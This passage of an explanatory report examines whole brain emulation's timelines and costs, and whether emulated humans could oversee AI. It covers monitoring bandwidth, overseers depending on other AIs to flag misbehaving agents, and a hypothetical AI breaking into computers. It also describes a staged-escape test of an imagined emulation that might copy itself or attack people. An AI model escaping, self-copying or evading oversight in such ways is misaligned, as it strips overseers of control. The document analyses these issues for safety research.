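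Preparing one cubic millimetre of brain tissue for expansion microscopy takes four or five days, most of it spent waiting for gels to set and labels to soak in. A large enough laboratory could treat thousands of blocks at once. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before researchers can test how their synapses change. A million tests might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many tests would be enough.

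The steps also have to happen in order. Researchers need some working rules for synapses before they can learn much from a mouse emulation, and they need a successful mouse emulation before they risk a human brain, because the scan destroys it. Assuming superintelligent AI and about $10 billion of equipment, the 2026 memo estimates that all the steps would take at least about six months, and more realistically over a year.

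Tests of learning could take longer still. To check that an emulated mouse ages and learns over six months as a real one does, researchers would have to observe a real mouse for six months. Checking whether an emulated person's character drifts over a year of their life would take four months if the emulation ran at three times human speed.

Schons also expects AI to help a great deal with some steps, but he doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Suppose a 20-year programme consists of ten years of analysis and design and ten years of physical work. If AI made the analysis and design a hundred times faster, the programme would still take just over ten years. Finishing in one year, as in the memo's scenario, would also require speeding up the physical work by building thousands of microscopes and running experiments in parallel. The two estimates are compatible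 because Schons describes a field with fewer than 500 dedicated researchers, while the memo describes a crash programme run by machines far more capable than people.

The year is also a minimum, and it assumes that someone chooses to begin. Whoever controls the first AGI would have to spend money on emulation instead of more AI, and would need a well-preserved brain to scan.

### How emulation could come sooner

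The best argument for an earlier date is that hardly anyone has tried. Dalrymple's $120 billion for microscopes is $12 billion a year over a decade, less than a third of Anthropic's estimated annual spending on computing. If a government funded emulation as generously as companies fund AI, it could pursue several scanning methods at once and build the factories before the science was finished. Money would help much less with finding the rules for how synapses change, because researchers don't yet know which measurements they need.

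Computers are also less of an obstacle than Sandberg's model assumed. Hardware was the last requirement met in 56% of the scenarios where emulation succeeded, but a cluster for one emulation would now cost around $1 billion, the top of his budget range. Scanning or neuroscience is therefore more likely to come last, and in his model emulation tended to arrive earlier when one of those came last. It could also arrive suddenly, with little public warning and enough spare computing power to run many emulations at once. But Sandberg allowed industrial-scale scanning research to begin at any time from 2014, and 12 years later it still has not begun.

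A pause in AI development would give emulation more time. If governments froze AI at its present level, researchers would have today's tools for tracing and modelling but no superintelligence to run a crash programme, so Schons's estimate of two decades or more would be a better guide than the memo's estimate of one year. If the pause began only after AI could automate most of the research, it might need to last just a few years.

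A simpler scan could save the most money. If the size and shape of a synapse reveal which receptors it has, the $3 billion X-ray scan would be enough without the 600,000 microscopes. Dalrymple thinks this would be extremely lucky, but researchers could test the idea fairly cheaply with the tissue samples he proposed.

People might also settle for a simpler first emulation. One that couldn't learn over the long term would not need rules for that kind of learning, and one that wasn't a copy of a particular person would not need a complete scan of any single brain. Either could arrive years before a faithful copy of a particular person.

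## Whether emulations could keep pace with AI or oversee it

If scanning and modelling eventually let a company run faithful emulations of a few dozen people, purpose-built AI will probably have reached human level by then, and its developers will still be improving it. An emulation starts out only as capable as the person it copies. For it to keep up, its owner would have to make it cleverer, give it better tools or make it cheaper to run, and any of these changes could make it less like that person.

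### Changing the emulated brain

Engineers could experiment more freely on an emulation than surgeons can on a living brain. They could strengthen one type of receptor throughout the emulation's brain, or add neurons to its cortex, and reload the saved state if the result was bad. But they would need to know which changes to try, and Hanson assumes that people will still understand brains too poorly to make more than a limited set of useful tweaks.

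Trial and error on many copies, which Shulman proposed, could make up for some of that ignorance. It would be slow, because testers can judge a change to someone's reasoning only after giving them time to reason. The lowest price in the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is $8,000 per subjective hour. At that price, testing one altered copy for a subjective week would cost $1.3 million, and testing a thousand would cost $1.3 billion (calculated here).

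Enlarging the brain would take more hardware. Byrnes suggested giving the cortex ten times as many neurons. Most of the brain's synapses are in the cortex, so the emulation might need nearly ten times as much memory, or close to 200,000 H100s instead of 20,000. The new neurons would also be untrained at first. If the person needed even two subjective years to learn to use them, that would take eight months at three times human speed.

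The memo points out that small chemical changes already alter people's personalities. Common antidepressants change how people process emotion, and a difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how they think. Making someone much cleverer is a far larger intervention. Patients who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, which suggests that many altered emulations would still work, but it is weaker evidence that they would still care about the same things.

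### Adding AI tools

Giving AI tools to an emulation threatens its identity less. The emulation could use AI models as a living scientist does, by writing requests and reading the answers. Engineers could also connect a model directly to the simulated neurons, which software can read and change without electrodes. The emulated person would then have to learn what the new signals meant, much as people learn to hear with a cochlear implant.

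Tools would help biological people too, and they would make an emulation's speed less valuable. Imagine a ten-day project in which AI can do nine days' worth of the work in one day. A biological person with the AI finishes in two days, one for the AI's part and one for their own. An emulation at three times human speed finishes in one day and eight hours, so its threefold speed makes the whole project only 1.5 times as fast. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

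An emulated person may keep their character through all this but have less influence. If an AI chooses the evidence, writes the plan and answers the objections, the person may approve conclusions they could not have reached or checked.

### Training a cheaper imitation

Distilling the emulation into an ordinary neural network could greatly reduce the computing power needed to run it. How well this works depends on what developers can use as training data. The memo suggests that if the brain divides cleanly into regions, they could train a network on the spikes entering and leaving each one. At one spike per neuron per second, a human brain produces 86 billion spikes every second. If developers can use only what the emulation says, they get about two and a half words a second, and training would take far longer.

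*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a shortcut in which developers would skip emulation and train a large model to predict recordings of living brains, as language models predict text. Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher, thought that models of roughly GPT-4's size could probably do this if enough good recordings existed. But she worried that the model might learn a process different from the brain's that gave the same outputs during training but behaved unpredictably in new situations. Another participant agreed that this could happen, but said that neural activity reveals more than words do about what produces behaviour. An emulation that calculates behaviour from the brain's measured structure avoids this problem, because its makers don't have to guess how a trained network will generalise.

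A distilled imitation is therefore a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. It may be good enough to answer a client's letters, but a supervisor of powerful AI will often face situations nobody has met before, where an imitation is least reliable.

Distillation also raises a moral problem, because producing the training data may mean running a person through years of experience. The resulting network might still fall behind AI. The memo argues that a network which faithfully copies human thinking also copies its inefficiencies, many of which come from the limits of brain chemistry. As developers remove more of these inefficiencies, there is less reason to call the network an emulation of anyone.

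### Bostrom's second transition and Hanson's age of ems

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered what would happen if emulations came before purpose-built AI. The world would go through one transition when emulations arrived and a second when AI overtook them. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he thought the second transition could be gentler than if biological humans met AI alone. AI would be less of a shock to a world that already had many fast emulations, and minds closer to the AI's own abilities would probably find it easier to control. The group leading in emulation might also have time to develop AI without much interference from rivals.

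However, the world would then have to survive two dangerous transitions, to emulations and then to AI, instead of one. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably make the AI transition safer, but that the combined effect was unclear. He thought the case for promoting emulation is better if people are unlikely to learn to control AI by themselves and if the two technologies would arrive at about the same time anyway.

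Hanson expects the same order, with a long period in between when emulations do most of the work. In a talk about *The Age of Em*, he described asking AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience how far their field had come in that time. They typically said 5–10% of the way to human-level abilities, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, covering the full distance would take two to four centuries.

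In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson estimates how long the era of emulations ("ems") would last before AI reached human level. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so if human-level AI is three centuries away at that rate, it is 20 doublings away. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain. An em economy might double every month, so those ten would take only ten months. But Hanson expects typical ems to experience a century or more during each doubling, so the era would last at least ten subjective centuries.

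An em has to run at 1,200 times human speed to live a century in a month. At five times human speed, ten months would feel like about four years, and at 100 times, like about 83 years. (These conversions were calculated for this report.) According to the memo, delays between chips would probably leave no time for computation above 100 times human speed. Slow, expensive emulations also would not make the economy double every month, so the era might last longer in calendar time.

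AI progress since then has undermined the forecast. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, which discusses GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, Hanson still guessed that emulations were a bit more likely than language-model AI to reach human level first. But a timeline of two to four centuries for human-level AI is very hard to reconcile with METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. Most estimates still put human emulation decades away, so Bostrom's second transition will probably come first, and emulations will arrive in a world that already has AGI.

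Hanson argues more convincingly in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* that mental work is so varied, and involves so many complex systems, that human brains could stay in use long after computers do most of it. This may well be right, but employers who still wanted human brains could hire biological people, who cost far less per hour than the first emulations would.

### Running safety researchers faster

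If emulations can't compete with AI at ordinary work, they might still help make AI safe. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. People usually propose giving alignment researchers more time by slowing AI down, or making them more productive. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* introduces a third option, which is to upload researchers and run them faster. OpenAI had proposed building an AI system to do alignment research, and the dialogue suggests that an uploaded human could do a similar job and might be easier to trust.

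Uploaded researchers would still have to wait for experiments, however fast they ran, because training and testing an AI model takes as long for them as for anyone else. They would also need to be able to learn, and Dalrymple expected his uploads to lack long-term memory, a severe handicap in a field where researchers need months to understand a problem.

In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, commenters imagine many short-lived copies of a person that split up a problem and pass on written results. They ask how long each copy would have to behave accurately for the group to be able to save the world from dangerous AI within five years.

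The post's author thinks that copies accurate for 30 seconds would be about as useful as existing language models. They couldn't tell good work from bad, so a group of them would either accept some terrible ideas or reject almost everything. The author is also sceptical of copies accurate for half an hour, finds five to ten hours more plausible, and thinks a month would probably be enough. Another commenter gives six-month copies a better than 20% chance. The author replies that a copy accurate for six months would be about as hard to make as one accurate indefinitely. If these guesses are roughly right, the emulations that are easiest to build would help little with alignment research.

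Emulations could also be research subjects. Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* suggests that emulation could improve our understanding of human nature enough to make alignment possible. The memo casts doubt on this because language models have already learned a lot about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains. An emulation might show how a person's values would change over centuries of reflection, which neither language models nor interviews can, but that is also the hardest kind of behaviour to emulate, speed up or check.

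### Copying trusted people to supervise AI

Another proposal is to copy a few trusted people and have the copies oversee AI systems by reading their reasoning and approving their riskier actions. Testers could examine one saved state thoroughly and start every overseer from it, but the overseers would then share blind spots.

The volume of text that AI agents could produce is a serious obstacle to oversight by emulations. The chips needed for one emulation could instead run about 64,000 AI agents that each write 800 words a minute, or 51 million words a minute in total. An emulation that reads 250 words a minute at human speed would read 1,250 at five times that speed. If chips were split equally between emulations and agents, the emulations could read about one word in 41,000 of what the agents wrote (calculated here). Other AI systems would have to select what the emulations read, so the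 emulations would depend on those systems to flag misbehavior by the agents.

Five biological people can read as much as one emulation running at five times human speed, and at $200 an hour each they cost $1,000 an hour, compared with $40,000 for the emulation. The emulation's main advantage is in emergencies, because it could do ten minutes of thinking in two, whereas adding more people doesn't make any of them think faster. That might matter if an AI were breaking into computers and someone had to decide whether to shut down a power grid. Usually, though, it would be cheaper to make the AI wait for a human answer.

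### Whether the emulation would deserve the same trust

People trust an emulated human more readily than an AI because it starts with human values and fails in familiar ways. As one participant in the 2023 dialogue says, we know roughly how human minds work and can recognise the signs that something is seriously wrong with one. Institutions also have long experience of guarding against human weaknesses, such as when banks require two signatures for large payments. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true human emulation would be an aligned or mostly aligned AGI, and that creating one would be worth the large risks because the danger from other AI is so great.

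Bostrom was less confident. *Superintelligence 27* reports two of his doubts: that humans are often not very nice, and that preserving a person's values might require a higher-fidelity emulation than making a useful worker would. The second is more worrying for oversight, because a company could confirm that an emulation's engineering skills are intact and still miss a loss of conscience.

**Small errors** in the model could cause such a loss by acting like a drug. The memo argues that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably be coherent and recognisable, but might slowly diverge from the original, the way people change on long-term medication. At worst, uploading might produce someone effectively drunk or insane. Small random errors might cancel out, but the post's author expects whole processes to be missing or distorted, so an emulation might fail to form new concepts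 or to feel dread when it should.

A participant in the dialogue hopes that experiments will reveal whether an emulation's behavior has the same causes as a biological brain's. Such experiments should be possible with mice. But scanning a particular person destroys their brain, so testers would have only old records and friends' memories to compare with the emulation.

**Power and isolation** could change even a perfect copy. The memo expresses doubt that a person would stay trustworthy in such extraordinary circumstances. An emulation running at 100 times human speed would experience 33 days during an eight-hour working day outside, and it might grow apart from the people it was supposed to protect. The first emulations would probably run at only one to three times human speed, so this worry is more serious for later ones.

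Power is a more immediate problem. A commenter on the post argues that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well, so greatly enhanced emulations would be dangerous even if no other AGI existed. The owner of the hardware would also have power, because they could pause, copy or edit an emulated overseer and replace it with a more obedient version. The public would therefore have to trust the owner as well as the emulated person.

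**Inspection** might also be easier with AI. The memo argues that researchers can see much more of the internal states of language models than of human brains, and will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing the models. An emulation would close part of this gap, since software could record every simulated neuron. But recording activity is easier than understanding it. A commenter on the post observes that researchers can already see every activation in an AI model and still have little idea how it thinks. AI would still have the advantage that developers can run huge numbers of experiments on it and retrain it when they find a fault.

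### What safety testing would do to an emulation

Doing the same to an emulated human would be very hard to justify. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imaginary emulation named Emma, whom a company makes by combining brain scans from thousands of volunteers. The company stages false escapes to see whether Emma will copy herself or attack people. When she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory and adjusts her brain. It makes her feel afraid whenever she has disloyal thoughts, until she stops having them, and it routinely deletes copies of her.

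Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs in this treatment, including destruction, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, confinement and exploitation. They see a strong presumption against creating and aligning such a mind until people have resolved these problems, though they don't claim that aligning one ethically is impossible.

This limits emulated overseers in particular, because making them trustworthy would involve some of the mistreatment. A test of whether someone will abuse power works best if they believe the power is real, so testers have to deceive them. The company also gives Emma an aversion to reflecting on her own values, which makes her safer but removes much of the moral judgement people would want from a human overseer.

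A volunteer could agree to the tests before being scanned, which Emma never did, and that is a good reply to some of the charges. But the volunteer could not agree on behalf of whoever the emulation became after many alterations, and Bradley and Saad give little weight to consent that depends on earlier deception and brainwashing. They also don't think a pleasant life afterwards would cancel the wrongs, because many of the copies that suffered would no longer exist, and benefiting one person does not make up for wronging another.

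Emma gets about 10 million subjective years of this testing in just under two years. All the AI chips in the world in March 2026 could have run about 1,000 emulations. At five times human speed, those emulations would need about 2,000 years to do as much testing, by this report's calculation. Early emulations would therefore suffer far less than Emma, and their owners would know much less about how the emulations behave.

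### Whether the research would speed up dangerous AI

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects to the research itself, arguing that progress will probably come in pieces, such as an accurate model of one neuron's learning or of a patch of cortex. AI developers, who are better than neuroscientists at turning ideas about intelligence into products, could use these partial emulations long before anyone had emulated a whole human brain. For example, a developer could take the cortex of an emulated mouse, enlarge it many times and train it like any other AI. The result might be powerful but have no human values.

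On this view, solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and only complete success would do good. The author doubts that a project could keep its methods secret for long enough. One company, Flourish, already has $500 million to look for the brain's "core algorithm". The author also warns against using machine learning to fill gaps in an emulation, because finding an algorithm that works is easier than finding the one the human brain uses.

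The memo reaches a much less alarming estimate. It assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.21% of a year's AI progress, or 0.8 days. The memo's low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days.

The 3% estimate is based partly on history. Neuroscience strongly influenced early neural networks and the convolutional networks used for images, but by the memo's count it contributed nothing to transformers, the design behind modern language models. The memo also considers a 20% chance per decade that a neuroscience discovery brings AI forward by five years. This averages one year per decade, or 10%, which is the memo's high figure for neuroscience's share.

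This is a reasonable estimate for a small, ordinary research programme, but it doesn't answer the post's main argument. The post accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, but attributes this to the limited progress of brain emulation. The memo also assumes that money spent on emulation is no more likely to lead to the crucial discovery than money spent on other neuroscience. If a $100 million project accounted for half the chance of that discovery, it would speed AI up by about 18 days per year instead of one day (10% × 50% × 365, calculated here). A project that came close to a human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars.

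The danger also depends on the kind of research. One commenter on the post, who supports mapping connectomes, agrees that a project aimed at full human emulation would be harmful, but argues that a connectome alone would tell AI developers little. It captures what an animal knows at one moment but not how the animal learns, and tens of thousands of papers about the mouse cortex already exist. The commenter also argues that copying a brain without understanding it would not be a shortcut, and gives the example of the 1972 video game Pong, which the fastest modern computer could not run in real time by simulating the individual transistors of its circuits.

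The same commenter thinks connectomes could help with alignment by revealing the circuits behind innate drives such as compassion and loneliness. These drives involve a few thousand small groups of neurons, and researchers carefully characterise only about ten groups a year, so the work would take centuries at the present rate. The post's author doubts that this would help much, and points out that a whole-brain map would also include the cortex. Mapping the brain seems less dangerous than discovering its learning rules, but an emulation that can do research needs both.

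### What a pause on AI would have to achieve

The case for emulation becomes much stronger if governments stop AI from advancing, because emulations would not have to keep up with machines that improve every few months. If governments did so before AI could do the most important work, an emulated expert's modest speed and ability to be copied would be advantages. Emulations might also have the chance Bostrom described to prepare for more advanced AI before it arrives.

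A pause that began today would probably have to last at least 20 years. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 36% chance of lasting 20 years and an 8% chance of lasting 50. For a 90% chance of lasting 20 years, the annual risk would have to be about 0.5%. (These probabilities are calculated here.)

A later pause could be shorter, but AI that could automate most of the research would leave emulations with less to contribute. Governments would have to pause AI development once AI could help build emulations but while human minds were still useful, and that period may be short or may not exist.

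Rules about the size of AI models would not be enough to prevent powerful AI, because companies could turn to emulation instead, as they do in Bradley and Saad's story, and partial emulations could then lead to powerful AI. The post's author makes this objection to a commenter who calls emulation the safest thing to fund after a ban. The commenter argues that ordinary researchers can check whether an emulated mouse behaves like a mouse, whereas nobody knows how to check that an AI is aligned. The author replies that emulation research is itself AGI research, so it would weaken the pause.

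Inspectors would also have to know what large computers were being used for. Thirty emulations need about 600,000 H100s, and a company licensed to run them would have enough computing power to train a forbidden AI model. The inspectors might have to protect the emulations too, since Emma's mistreatment happens during a pause.

Preparing for such a pause now may not be worth much. The memo puts the chance that emulations are useful and the world agrees on a moratorium at about 1%. It estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would make emulations arrive about 0.3 months sooner. Even in the best case, that would raise the chance of their arriving before the moratorium collapsed by less than one percentage point. These estimates assume that AGI does most of the work of developing emulations, so they are of little use for judging an earlier pause, when humans would have to do that work.

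The pause would also have to continue after the first emulations arrived, to give them time to make advanced AI safe. Emulations running at three times human speed would need another ten years to do 30 subjective years of alignment research.
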